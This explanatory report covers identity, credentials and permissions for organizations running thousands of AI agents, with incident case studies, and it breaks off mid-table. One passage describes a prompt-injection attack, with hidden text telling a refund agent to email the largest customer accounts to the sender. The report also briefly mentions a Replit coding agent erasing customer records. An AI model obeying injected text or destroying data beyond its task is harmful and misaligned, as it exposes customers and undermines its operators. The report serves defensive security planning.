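# Identity and authorization in organizations that run thousands of AI agents

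## What are identity and authorization, and why does an AI agent need them?

Identity and access management is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what on an organization's systems. It combines authentication, which proves which person or program is making a request, with authorization, which decides whether to allow that request. When an office worker logs in with a password and a code from her phone, she is authenticating herself, and her authorization determines which folders she can open. The field first focused on employees and later expanded to conventional programs, such as a nightly backup, which usually run under service accounts that belong to software rather than to a person.

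An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses the steps and uses tools to act on other systems, such as by reading a customer's record, changing an order or sending an email. An organization's fleet is all the agents it runs. The organization has to know which agents exist, prove which one is acting, decide what each may do and notice when one goes wrong. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies issued joint guidance on agents. The risks it lists include privilege escalation (software gaining more access than anyone meant it to have) and gaps in accountability. The established remedy is to give each agent its own identity and list of permissions, as firms do for each employee. It is far from clear that this still works with thousands of agents.

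### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company's support agent handles refunds. A customer writes that the company charged her twice. To check, the agent needs to read her record in the customer database.

The company's systems must first be able to tell this agent from everything else on the network. Security engineers use the word principal for any person or program that a system can recognize and grant access to. The customer's account manager is a principal, and so is the agent, under an identifier such as "refund-agent-0417". An identifier that belongs to software is called a non-human identity. Any program could send that identifier, so the agent's software also holds a credential, which is a secret, key or certificate that a principal uses to authenticate. The software presents the credential to an authorization server, which checks credentials and issues tokens.

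If the credential is genuine, the authorization server returns an access token, a short-lived credential that identifies its holder and specifies what it allows. This one might contain the agent's identifier, permission to read customer records, a restriction to the customer database, and an expiry time ten minutes away.

The agent sends its request with the token attached. The database verifies that the token is authentic and current, and that the authorization server issued it only for this database. It then checks the agent's grants. A grant is one permission that one principal holds on one system, here permission for refund-agent-0417 to read records in the customer database. The grant exists, so the database returns the record. If the token were missing or out of date, the database would refuse the request with the standard web code 401. If the token were valid but did not cover the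 request, the code would be 403. Either way, the database adds a line to the audit log, the stored record of which principal did what, and when.

Beyond these checks, an administrator must decide which grants the agent should have. The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving a principal only the access its task needs. The refund agent needs to read customer records but not delete them, so a careful administrator grants only the first permission. But the administrator can misjudge what the task needs. Too little access stops legitimate work, and surplus access goes unused until something misuses it.

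Credentials also need to be rotated and revoked. Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one, on a schedule or after a suspected leak, and revocation means cancelling a credential or a grant before it expires. Both matter because the most common kind of token is a "bearer" token. *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that a bearer token carries no proof that its holder is the rightful one, and anyone who obtains it can use it. If the token expires after ten minutes, a thief can use it only until then. NIST writes much of the guidance that security departments follow, and in September it finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

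An agent can act in its own name, but it often acts for somebody else, such as a support clerk who has asked it to clear her queue. She could give the agent her password, which NIST reports is common. The database then cannot distinguish the agent from the clerk, the agent can do everything she can, and the log records her as the author of whatever it does. The alternative is delegation, in which one principal passes part of its authority to another, which keeps its own name. South (2025) argues in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, that delegation should replace this kind of impersonation, with the agent proving what the user has allowed it to do while staying identifiable as distinct from the user.

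### OAuth and the Model Context Protocol

Much of this follows OAuth, a standard that lets a user or an organization give software limited access without sharing a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on another website. If she gives the service her password, it has to store the password, can reach everything in her account, and loses access only when she changes the password, which also cuts off every other service that relied on it. Under OAuth, she logs in to an authorization server that the photo website trusts and approves the request there. The printing service then receives an access token for the photos alone. Software can also obtain a token with its own credential and no user present, on terms arranged beforehand, as the refund agent did above. For tasks that outlast a token,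 the authorization server may issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardizes how agents reach their tools. Before that, every new data source required its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. With MCP, the owner of a database or application puts it behind an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools ("find customer", "issue refund") and runs them on request. An MCP client on the agent's side makes the calls. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits in July 2026. Downloads don't measure the number of agents, but the figure leaves little doubt that the protocol is widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing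 MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 servers in the directory for its model Claude.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) borrows from OAuth for access control. Under its *Authorization* (2026) specification, the MCP server does the job that the customer database did in the example. The client must attach a token to every request, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other system. When a token is too narrow, the server should name the missing permissions in its refusal. The client can then ask the authorization server for a broader token, which is called step-up authorization. Authorization is optional, so an implementer can leave it out and still comply with the protocol, and South recalls that the initial design did not include authentication at all. A company therefore cannot assume that anything checks what an agent may do just because the agent uses MCP.

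### What an agent changes

South points out that, for the database in the example, an agent is one more client, and NIST presents shared passwords, long-lived keys and overly broad access as problems that security staff have been fighting for decades. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) puts more emphasis on what has changed, because traditional identity systems assume long-lived human accounts, whereas agents can be short-lived, update themselves and act for many users at once. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the OAuth working group has been examining whether its long-standing assumptions hold once software acts with less direct human involvement. These positions are compatible. The sequence of token, check and log entry is the same whether a language model or a payroll program sends the request,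 and the difficult part is deciding beforehand which grants the sender should have.

In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe that the code of a conventional system fixes which component calls which. An engineer can therefore read the code and work out in advance which permissions a program needs. If a nightly billing program reads the invoice table and writes to the ledger, the engineer can give it those two permissions permanently. An AI agent, by contrast, receives a goal and works out the steps while it runs. An agent handling a refund may find the double charge in the customer's record at once, or the record may mention a replacement parcel, which leads the agent to the shipping system, then to old correspondence, then to the payment processor. Zhou and Zhang point out that different routes to the same goal touch different resources, and that permission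 for one route may not cover another.

Least privilege is hard to apply when nobody can specify in advance what access a task will need. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to do this in a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, but did not offer an answer. An administrator can grant everything the agent might need, but this leaves most of the access unused and open to misuse. Or she can grant little and let the agent request more as it works, through something like MCP's step-up procedure, but then a person or system has to answer each request. NIST warns that people who face too many such requests start to click "allow" by reflex.

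Broad access that is tolerable for an employee may not be tolerable for an AI agent. Companies give employees fairly broad roles, even though employees are unpredictable too. A support clerk can usually open any customer's file, and her employer trusts her not to look up her neighbors. That trust depends on the fact that she opens only a few dozen files a day and can lose her job over one of them. An agent works much faster and has no job to lose, and NIST says agents can "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths" toward a goal.

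Text that an agent reads can also redirect it, and this difference is the more troubling one for security. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text in the same context, and it does not reliably keep them apart. Suppose the complaint about the double charge ends with an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to look up the hundred largest accounts and email them to the sender. The agent might comply. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

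The checks described earlier would not stop it. The credential is genuine, the token is current, and the grant to read customer records covers all hundred accounts, so the database returns the records and the log shows access by an authorized agent. Zhou and Zhang state the principle that information may influence an agent's decisions without giving the agent any authority. The database cannot apply that principle because it receives the request but not the reason for it.

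Access control can still limit the damage. If the token covered only the record of the customer who wrote in, the agent could fetch one account instead of a hundred. A rule that the agent may email only that customer would help less, since the customer may be the attacker. Narrow grants also protect the company only if the agent can't reach other credentials. NIST cautions that even a strictly limited agent may find an orphaned credential, one that nobody manages any more, and use it to widen its access.

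### A company with 5,000 agents

Suppose the company with the refund agent runs 5,000 agents and each holds six grants. The refund agent's six grants might let it read customer records, read orders, read shipments, add notes to a complaint, issue refunds up to a limit and email the customer. Suppose also that each agent takes 200 actions a day, where an action is one request to another system. The company then has 30,000 grants to manage and one million actions a day to check and log.

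These figures are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Any of them could be ten times larger or smaller at a real company, and the totals that depend on it would change in proportion. Busier agents would add checks and log entries but no grants, while agents with wider duties would need more grants even if they did no more work.

South predicts that manual or granular authorization will become "untenable" as agents and the tools they reach multiply. The job involves computing, administration and human judgment, and the prediction could be true of some of these and not others. The computing consists of verifying a token, looking up a grant and writing to the log for each action. A million actions a day is an average of about 12 a second, or about 35 if they all fall within an eight-hour working day. The administration consists of keeping 5,000 identities, their credentials and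 30,000 grants correct while agents appear, take on new tasks and disappear. Finally, someone has to judge whether a grant is still justified, or whether a permitted action was the right one.

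## How many agents do organizations run, and do they know which ones?

The company with 5,000 agents has to decide what counts as one agent before that number means anything. "Agent" can mean a definition, the combination of instructions, model and tools that a developer sets up once. It can also mean a deployed copy of that definition with its own identifier, such as refund-agent-0417, or a session, which is one run of a copy from the start of a task to the end. Many agents also start temporary sub-agents that each handle one part of a task, such as searching old correspondence, and then disappear.

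Suppose a company's developers wrote 200 agent definitions and the company runs 25 copies of each, for a total of 5,000 deployed copies. Together, the copies take a million actions a day. If an average session takes ten actions and starts three sub-agents, the copies run 100,000 sessions and start 300,000 sub-agents a day. The company could truthfully report 200 agents if it counts definitions, 5,000 if it counts deployed copies, or 300,000 a day if it counts sub-agents.

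The work of managing grants also depends on whether an organization assigns them to definitions, copies or sessions. Six grants for each copy would total 30,000, but only 1,200 would be needed if all copies of a definition shared one set. If every session received six new grants, software would have to issue 600,000 a day.

### Digital employees and homemade agents at BNY

The New York bank BNY runs some very formal agents and a much larger number of informal ones. Microsoft, which supplies the bank with cloud computing and AI assistants, describes nearly 140 "digital employees" there. Each has a login, an employee number in the corporate directory and a human supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output. An idea passes through sixteen steps of review boards, compliance gates and risk evaluations before it becomes a working agent. The bank deliberately gave its first digital employee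 for payments a narrow job. It works out which country a vendor's address is in and submits the corrected payment to a person for review. BNY is also developing a formal process for deciding when to deploy a digital employee, with onboarding, scorecards and eventually a planned offboarding.

Even so, 140 is the number of digital employees, not agents, and one digital employee can be a bundle of several agents, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"*. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, said the bank gives the bundle a login and an email address so that it can "essentially operate as a human would inside the environment". The login alone doesn't identify which agent in the bundle is acting.

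Staff build the informal agents. More than one in three has built a custom agent on Eliza, the bank's internal AI platform, according to Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*. About 50,000 people work on Eliza, so if a third of them built one agent each, they made nearly 17,000, or about 120 for every digital employee. Neither Forrester nor Microsoft reports how many of these agents are still in use.

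Some of the 17,000 may not be agents in the sense used here. Forrester calls most current deployments "agentish at best", meaning a language model with a standing instruction and a few tools. A list of custom agents could show no difference between one that fetches a report from a client database, which needs grants, and one that only summarizes a report its builder pastes in, which doesn't.

Formal agents are few because each one takes reviewers' time and a supervisor's attention. Sending 17,000 custom agents through the same sixteen steps would take about 270,000 steps. BNY can still look up its informal agents because staff built them on one platform that the bank controls. Agents that employees build on their laptops or in outside services are harder to find.

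### Ratios of software to people

Most published figures compare the number of non-human identities, rather than the number of agents, with the number of employees. Almost all of these figures come from companies that sell tools for managing non-human identities.

*The Ultimate Guide To Non-Human Identities* (Choda, 2025) gives a range of 25 to 50 non-human identities per person, without a method and beside a chart from the vendor Oasis Security. *What are Non-Human Identities?* (Zimerman, 2024), by an Oasis co-founder, had earlier given a range of 10 to 50, also without a source. By October 2024, Oasis Security (2024) was using an average of 20. *Insecurity in the shadows*, from the vendor Silverfort, gives 30 to 50 for companies that run some systems themselves and some in the cloud. Choda defines a non-human identity as an entity or a credential, so a program with three keys could count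 three times. None of these figures separates AI agents from other software.

The ratio of 82 machine identities to each human comes from CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025). The market researcher Vanson Bourne surveyed 2,600 security decision-makers for CyberArk, which sells identity security. CyberArk gave no separate figure for agents, but press coverage soon applied the ratio to them. VentureBeat wrote that "AI agents and machines" outnumber people 82 to 1. TechRadar's *AI agents are fuelling an identity and security crisis for organizations* attributes the same ratio to new research from a different vendor, Rubrik, about a surge caused by agents.

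Palo Alto Networks' newer survey, *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), does separate them. It reports a ratio of 109 to 1, with AI agents making up 79 of the 109. Palo Alto Networks also sells identity security, and Vanson Bourne again conducted the survey, this time of 2,930 decision-makers.

The figure of 79 agent identities per person is hard to reconcile with other figures. Subtracting it from 109 leaves 30 identities per person for all conventional software, compared with 82 for all software, including agents, a year earlier. Either conventional identities fell by more than half, or agents already made up most of the 82. Neither seems likely, given that CyberArk's respondents had expected machine identities to double during 2025. At 79 per person, a bank with BNY's 50,000 people would have almost four million agent identities. BNY has 140 digital employees and perhaps 17,000 custom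 agents, which is far fewer unless one counts every session or sub-agent.

The respondents were also estimating, and about 86% of them were top executives or senior managers, whose estimates may be far from what technical staff see. On another question, 54% of top executives believed that their organization was completely effective at continuously enforcing least privilege, while 61% of the practitioners who do the work disagreed.

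Two vendors counted the identities in their customers' systems instead of surveying the customers. Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) gives an average of 915 users and 41,605 service accounts per organization in the cloud. That is about 45 service accounts per user, but the report calls it a "40,000x difference", apparently because the averages were subtracted instead of divided. Sysdig (2025) then announced in a press release that machines outnumber humans 40,000 to 1. When the company excluded the 11% of organizations with excessive counts, the averages fell to 152 users and 5,330 service accounts, or 35 to 1.

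Sysdig also found that the number of "users" depends heavily on each cloud provider's rules. Microsoft's Azure adds a user whenever somebody logs in to another application, so one employee with six Office programs counts as seven users. Nearly 15% of organizations had no user accounts at all, probably because their staff log in through an outside service. *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl* (Cabra, 2025) gives the other count, a ratio of 144 software identities to each human one among customers of the vendor Entro. Together, these counts make it plausible that software identities outnumber staff by dozens to one at many companies, but they don't measure how many of those identities belong to agents.

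### Gartner's forecast of 150,000 agents

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicts that the average company in the global Fortune 500, a list of the largest companies by revenue, will have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Its announcement includes neither a definition of an agent nor a method. The forecast implies growth of more than 10,000 times in three years, or a doubling about every twelve weeks.

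Gartner's 2025 figure of fewer than 15 agents per company seems low. It implies fewer than 7,500 agents across all 500 companies, yet BNY alone had over 100 digital employees in October 2025. VentureBeat reports that users of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, created over a million in a single quarter. Many of those users surely work outside those 500 companies, and many of the agents may have been experiments. Still, the 2025 figure makes sense only if Gartner was counting large, formal deployments. If the 2028 figure also includes agents that employees build for themselves, a good part of the growth comes from a broader definition of an agent.

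The forecast is therefore weak evidence for any particular number, but it indicates the scale that companies are being told to prepare for. With six grants each, 150,000 agents would hold 900,000 grants, thirty times as many as the illustrative company has.

### Why inventories go stale

An agent registry is an organization's inventory of its agents, with the owner, purpose and access of each. The comparable list for people stays fairly accurate because other departments need it too. When a company hires someone, the personnel department creates a record so that it can pay her, and that record prompts the IT department to open her accounts. IT changes her access when she transfers and closes her accounts when she leaves. Security staff call this the joiner-mover-leaver process. It fails fairly often even for people, and one respondent to the Palo Alto Networks survey complained of former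 employees who "still have access to things they shouldn't".

Agents, unlike employees, have no payroll record. Zimerman points out that developers and employees using no-code tools often create non-human identities without going through a central IT team. NHI Mgmt Group, Choda's organization, adds that people can create agents in minutes, often outside the company's identity systems. It is even easier to miss when an agent changes jobs. An employee might add a payment tool to an agent that used to summarize complaints, and that may take only one changed setting. When she no longer needs the agent, she stops using it, but its credential may keep working.

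The number of missed events could be large. If agents at the illustrative company are useful for six months on average, the company must create and retire about 10,000 a year to keep 5,000 running, or about 40 of each every working day. By comparison, a company that has 5,000 employees and replaces a fifth of them each year has about four arrivals and four departures every working day. If staff fail to report one in five abandoned agents, the registry gains 2,000 outdated entries a year, and after two and a half years it lists as many abandoned agents as live ones.

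Surveys suggest that few organizations keep full track of their non-human identities. Only 5.7% say they can accurately inventory all of them, according to Silverfort data in BetaNews' *Why non-human identities are a security priority*. Digital IT News' *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security Report Released* describes a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 78% of organizations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities. Both results serve vendors' interests, and one vendor, Oasis Security, commissioned the second survey. But respondents had little reason to make their employers look worse than they are, and a company without a removal policy will probably fail to remove many identities it no longer needs.

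*Identity security for AI agents* (Anthony, 2026) reports that speakers at an industry conference in October called for every agent to have a named human owner. An owner's departure would then be a signal to reassign or remove her agents, but this would not help with agents she forgets while she still works there.

### Finding agents that nobody registered

Companies also search for agents directly. They can start with the authorization server's sign-in records, which already exist. A security team can list every non-human identity that obtained a token in the past 90 days and compare the list with the registry. But an agent that uses its builder's password will appear as its builder, ten agents that share a key will appear as one, and an agent that runs once a year may not appear at all.

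Network traffic can reveal agents that use no company identity. A laptop that contacts an AI provider every few seconds all night is probably running an agent. During the day it is harder to tell an agent from an employee typing questions into a chatbot. An agent that runs inside a supplier's service may never send traffic through the company's network. Microsoft extended its network controls to agents on employees' devices and agents built in Copilot Studio when it launched its agent registry, Agent 365, in spring 2026. It offers the controls partly as a way for companies to identify AI services they have not approved.

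A registry can also synchronize with the platforms where developers build agents by copying each platform's own list. Microsoft offered a preview of this for Amazon's and Google's agent platforms. Synchronization should find idle agents as well as busy ones, but only on platforms that someone has connected. A registry can have gaps even within one supplier's products. Microsoft warns that some older blueprints, the templates from which a company creates many agent identities, may not appear in Agent 365 until somebody registers them. Its separate screen for identity administrators shows only agents that have an identity in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, so two administrators at the same company could see different totals.

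To find agents on laptops, an organization has to scan the laptops. Microsoft began with Windows devices and a single program, OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on the user's computer, and planned to add coding agents such as Claude Code. This kind of scan detects software it recognizes, so it is likely to miss a script that an analyst wrote, and it can't reach personal laptops that the company doesn't manage. It also finds installed programs rather than running sessions, and each program may have many sessions or none. Microsoft planned to show which MCP servers, identities and cloud resources each local agent could reach. That would help a security team more than a longer list of agents, because the team could start with the ones that can do the most damage.

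Someone then has to merge the results. One agent may appear as a service account in the sign-in records, under a project name on the platform, and as a program on a laptop, so a careless merge would count it three times. Palo Alto Networks' *How to Assess Maturity When Machine Identities Outnumber Humans 109:1* (2026) proposes measuring how many hours a company needs to produce a complete inventory. If the illustrative company took three weeks, its inventory would be missing about 600 new agents when it was finished.

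Each agent that an organization discovers also needs an owner who can explain what it is for. Oasis Security sells software that infers the likely owner from logs and lets that person confirm it. If the person who built the agent has left the company, the logs may lead to an account that no longer belongs to anyone.

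## What does the record of service accounts show?

Large organizations have used service accounts for decades to run backups, payroll exports and monitoring. Long before they had AI agents, companies had accounts that nobody could explain. Security staff commonly see an agent as "just another service account". If they are right, a company can manage its agents with tools it already owns, but it should also expect the faults those tools have failed to prevent.

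### How service accounts go wrong

Most of the faults arise because removing access that a program still needs breaks the program and draws a complaint the same morning, while leaving access that it no longer needs may cause no trouble for years.

Suppose a developer sets up a payroll export. The first run fails because the program lacks a permission, so he adds one and tries again. After the fourth failure he gives the program a broad, predefined role, and the export works. An overly broad role causes no error message, so nothing prompts him to narrow it.

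He is also the person who knows which permissions the export uses. When he changes jobs, his successor finds an account called "svc-export-2", can't tell what depends on it, and sensibly leaves it alone. Later the company switches payroll suppliers and the export stops, but the account and its key still work. The logs may not show whether the account is safe to delete, because a program that has been idle for eleven months could prepare the annual tax filing.

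Sharing an account usually begins as a shortcut. A new account might require a form and a week's wait, so someone gives a second program the first one's key. Suppose five programs share an account and each needs six grants that the others don't. The account then holds 30 grants, every program has five times the access it needs, and the audit log shows the same name for all five. Replacing the key means updating all five programs at once, which gives people a reason to delay it. Companies are already doing the same with agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat an agent as a principal in its own right.

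Keys end up in code because a program that runs unattended has nobody to type its password. The developer must put the key somewhere the program can read it, and the quickest place is the code itself. Every colleague who downloads the code then has a copy of the key, which stays in the version history even after someone deletes it from the current version. Datadog (2025), which sells monitoring and security software, also names build logs and container images (packaged programs, ready to run) as places where keys frequently leak. Thieves have automated the search for keys. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) describes Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through shared software packages and collects cloud credentials from the machines it reaches. One Shai-Hulud campaign leaked hundreds of cloud credentials.

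### How old the keys are

For the 2026 study, Datadog examined security settings at thousands of its customers in September. For each user account on Amazon's cloud, AWS, with at least one active key, it recorded the age of the oldest. It made similar counts for service accounts on Google Cloud and applications registered in Microsoft's Entra. The table combines these results with those from Datadog (2024) and its 2025 edition. The 2026 figure for keys over a year old is the total minus the accounts whose keys were newer.

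| Accounts with an active key | Over 1 year old, 2024 | Over 1 year old, 2025 | Over 1 year old, 2026 | Over 3 years old, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS users | 60% | 59% | 57% | 30% |
| Google Cloud service accounts | 62% | 55% | 59% | 29% |
| Microsoft Entra applications | 46% | 40% | 34% | 13% |

Datadog found that more than a quarter of Google Cloud service accounts with keys have one over three years old, up from about 17% in 2023. Among AWS users with keys, who can be people as well as programs, the share rose from 20% to 30% over the same period. Datadog benefits from alarming results, but it read the ages of the keys from its customers' systems instead of asking managers to estimate them.

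The rise could have happened without companies becoming more careless, because many are moving their programs to temporary credentials. Among organizations that deploy to AWS with GitHub Actions, a service for building and releasing software automatically, 54% now use only temporary credentials to do so, up from 37% in 2024. If new programs no longer receive keys, the accounts that still have them will increasingly be old ones. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since 43% of the AWS users with keys had received them within the past year.

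The use of AI services is adding to the number of keys. A program that calls a language model in the cloud can authenticate with a temporary credential or a permanent key, and the choice seems to depend heavily on the provider's default. Microsoft's Azure creates permanent keys by default for its AI service, and 97% of the organizations using it keep that default. Only 17% of organizations using Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent, use permanent keys.

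Sysdig reported in 2024 that its customers used only 2% of the permissions they had granted, and Microsoft reported 1% for its own sample a year earlier. Both companies were selling software that finds surplus permissions. The percentages are low partly because a ready-made cloud role can contain thousands of permissions, and a program that uses 20 out of 2,000 scores 1%. The surplus is real, but these percentages give a permission to list file names the same weight as a permission to delete a database, even though one dangerous surplus permission was enough to expose the email of Microsoft executives.

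### An old test application at Microsoft

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a hacking group it attributes to Russian intelligence had been reading its employees' email. Microsoft said the intrusion began in late November 2023 with password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. The group guessed the password to an account in an old test environment, where the company did not require a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

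From there the attackers took control of an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment because nobody had revoked it. They created more applications and a new user account to approve them. They then used the test application to grant their applications a role that could open any mailbox in the company's email system. They read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Microsoft detected them on January 12, about seven weeks after they got in.

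A second proof of identity would probably have stopped the first step of the attack. The more serious gap was that a test application could still grant access to production systems after its purpose had ended. An owner who had to justify that access every year might have removed it. A separate identity for each program would not have helped, because the test application already had one and the attackers used it.

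### The Drift tokens

Drift is a chat tool for sales websites, owned by the software company Salesloft. Customers used OAuth to connect it to their own databases, most often at Salesforce, so Drift held an access token for each customer. Salesloft, drawing on work by the security firm Mandiant, reported that attackers had access to its code repositories between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens. Google's threat researchers found that the attackers used the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18 to export customers' Salesforce records, which they searched for passwords and cloud keys that people had pasted into support requests.

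The Drift token theft reached more than 700 organizations. Kolhe (2026), in *Identity and Authorization*, blames tokens that stayed active for months after the work that needed them had ended. Expiry would have protected customers who had stopped using Drift, but it would have done little for those who still used it, because the product needed working tokens to function. Kolhe, who leads the agent security business at the identity vendor Okta, also says the theft and five other failures share a single root cause, which is that systems "still treat agents like users". But the attackers stole ordinary bearer tokens and used them, and nothing in the theft depended on software choosing its own steps.

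Two controls would have limited the damage even for active customers. The first is narrower access, because a sales chat tool may need to add a contact but hardly needs to export every support case. The second is accepting Drift's token only from Drift's own network addresses. Okta reported that this kind of restriction blocked the attackers when they tried a stolen token on its Salesforce system.

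Each customer's connection to Drift already had its own token, separate from those of the customer's other applications. This didn't prevent the theft, because Drift kept the tokens where one intruder could take them all, but it made the response simpler. On August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every Drift token without having to change any other application. If Drift had shared an account with other programs, each customer would have had to work out which of those programs would break when the account's credentials were cancelled. A company that must replace many credentials in a hurry can also overlook some, as Cloudflare did in 2023.

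### The hijacked AI tool at Binance

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 involved one of the company's AI tools. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, quotes extensively from Binance's November 3 report, which refers to three employees as engineers A, B and C.

Engineer A worked on the systems that run Binance's cryptocurrency wallets. In June he clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered version of a common developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and rotated his credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what he did and who he worked with. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the attackers approached engineer B through a recruitment site, posing as a company that did not exist.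 After several interviews, they asked him to download a coding test that contained malware, and he did so on his work computer.

On October 20 the attackers used engineer B's computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through it took over the computers of engineers A and C. On A's computer they found a token that let its holder deploy containers on Binance's systems. Nine days later they logged in to C's computer, used A's stolen credentials to deploy a container, and ran a script against the service that signs transfers out of the wallets. Five wallets sent 233 million units of the currency XRP to the attackers within four minutes. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, from the day after the theft, mentions no sign that a wallet's private key had leaked, and the attackers evidently did not need one because they could get the service to sign for them.

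Neither Muncaster nor Constantin explains how the AI tool could reach two other employees' computers or whose identity it used, so it is unclear whether a separate identity would have helped. If the tool acted under engineer B's name, giving it its own identity would have let Binance bar it from running commands on colleagues' machines. If it already had its own identity, with broad access to many machines, the attackers could use that access by instructing the tool from B's computer. In that case, the tool would have needed to check what B himself was allowed to do before acting for him. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that it considered them inadequate.

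The deployment token is easier to assess. The June rotation had replaced engineer A's credentials, but his job still carried the same authority, and by October his new computer held a new token for the attackers to find. A token that expired within minutes would have been harder to steal and use later, although attackers who controlled his computer could perhaps have waited for the next one. Requiring a second engineer to approve any deployment near the signing service would have been a stronger obstacle. But the attackers also controlled C's computer, so the second approval would have had to come from a separate device or from someone outside the team.

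In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert blames failures in workplace AI security as well as the fake interviews. Apart from the AI tool, little in the sequence was new. An investigator ten years ago would have recognized the fake recruiter, the malware on a laptop and the powerful token in the wrong place.

### Is an agent just another service account?

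In at least two of these thefts, the attackers abused an identity that already belonged to a single application. Separate identities helped the Drift customers recover but did not keep the attackers out. It mattered more whether each identity had an owner, an end date and narrow access, and those three requirements apply to agents with little change.

Datadog takes roughly the "just another service account" position, that AI changes the speed and scale of cloud security "but not its fundamentals". Otsuka and colleagues argue instead that identity for agents needs a new design from first principles. They point out that an agent, unlike a person, has no body, little continuity from one task to the next and no legal standing. The same is true of a nightly backup program, and companies have given such programs accounts for decades. Their much stronger argument against relying on service accounts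 is that an agent can respond differently to identical inputs, so a credential that proves which agent is acting doesn't guarantee what it will do.

Expiry may suit agents better than it suits older software. A backup program can run for ten years, whereas the agents at the illustrative company are useful for six months on average. If every agent's access ended after six months unless its owner renewed it, doing nothing would remove the access instead of preserving it, which would reverse the imbalance behind most of the old faults. The owners of 5,000 agents would have to make about 10,000 decisions a year, or 40 every working day across the company. Without expiry, the 2,000 agents that staff abandon each year without reporting them could leave behind 12,000 unneeded grants, compared with the 30,000 that the company uses. With expiry, a forgotten renewal stops an agent that someone still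 needs, but that person can at least see the failure.

Unlike a service account, an agent has no fixed list of expected actions, because it chooses its steps as it runs. An administrator can log everything a service account does for 90 days, keep the permissions it used and remove the rest. An engineer can then check the remaining permissions against the code, in case the program needs others for something it does only once a year.

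The same method is unreliable for an agent. Each deployed copy of the refund agent takes 200 actions a day at ten per session, so it runs 20 sessions a day, or 1,800 in 90 days. If one session in 2,000 requires checking the delivery company's claims system, there is a 41% chance that a particular copy never opens that system in that time. The administrator would have no code to check for whether the agent might still need the permission. She would remove it, and the agent would fail the first customer whose case required it.

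She could do better by combining the logs of all 25 copies that share the refund agent's definition. In the resulting 45,000 sessions, a permission needed in one session out of 2,000 would almost certainly show up. But the combined list would also include any access that one copy used by mistake or because of a prompt injection, so someone would have to judge each unusual entry. The list might also be out of date as soon as a developer changed the model or its instructions. Security teams that detect attacks by looking for departures from normal behavior face a similar difficulty.

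Even a correct list gives less control over an agent than over a service account. A payroll export with permission to delete records will delete them only if its code includes that step or someone steals its key. An agent with the same permission might delete them without any such step in its code. Kolhe cites a coding agent from the software company Replit that erased 1,206 customer records in seconds. Agents are also open to attacks that don't require stealing a credential. The intruders at Microsoft had to guess a password, those at Salesloft had to break into a cloud environment, and those at Binance had to invent a company and hold job interviews. An attacker using prompt injection may only need to place a sentence in a document that the agent reads.

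How much of this applies depends on the agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes designs that range from workflows fixed by the developer to workflows the language model chooses as it runs, and from a few known tools to arbitrary ones. BNY's first digital employee for payments, which works out the country in a vendor's address and passes the correction to a person, appears to be near the fixed end. A company could reasonably give such an agent a service account with a short list of permissions and treat anything outside the list as a fault. The refund agent, whose steps change with the complaint, would need a list broad enough to cover steps it seldom takes.

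## Should every agent have its own identity, and how are thousands issued?

The company has to attach the refund agent's permissions to some identity. The agent could work under a clerk's account, share a service account with other agents, have its own identity, or receive a new one for each session. Guidance from CISA and its partner agencies recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity, according to Enterprise Security Tech, and NIST wants agents to be "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions. Both recommendations rule out lending the agent a clerk's account. Whether they also rule out a shared account depends on whether "agent" means an agent's definition or each deployed copy of it.

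### Four arrangements at the illustrative company

The table uses the same figures as before: 200 agent definitions with 25 deployed copies each, 100,000 sessions a day and six grants per identity. Each shared account serves the 25 copies of one definition.

| Arrangement | Who appears in the audit log | What an attacker who controls one agent can reach | What the company has to administer |
|---|---|---|---|
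| A person's account | The clerk | Everything the clerk can open | No new identities, but no separate control over the agent |
| A shared service account | "refund-agent", which could be any of 25 copies | Whatever the account's six grants cover | 200 identities and 1,200 grants |
| One identity per copy | "refund-agent-0417" | Whatever that copy's six grants cover | 5,000 identities and 30,000 grants |
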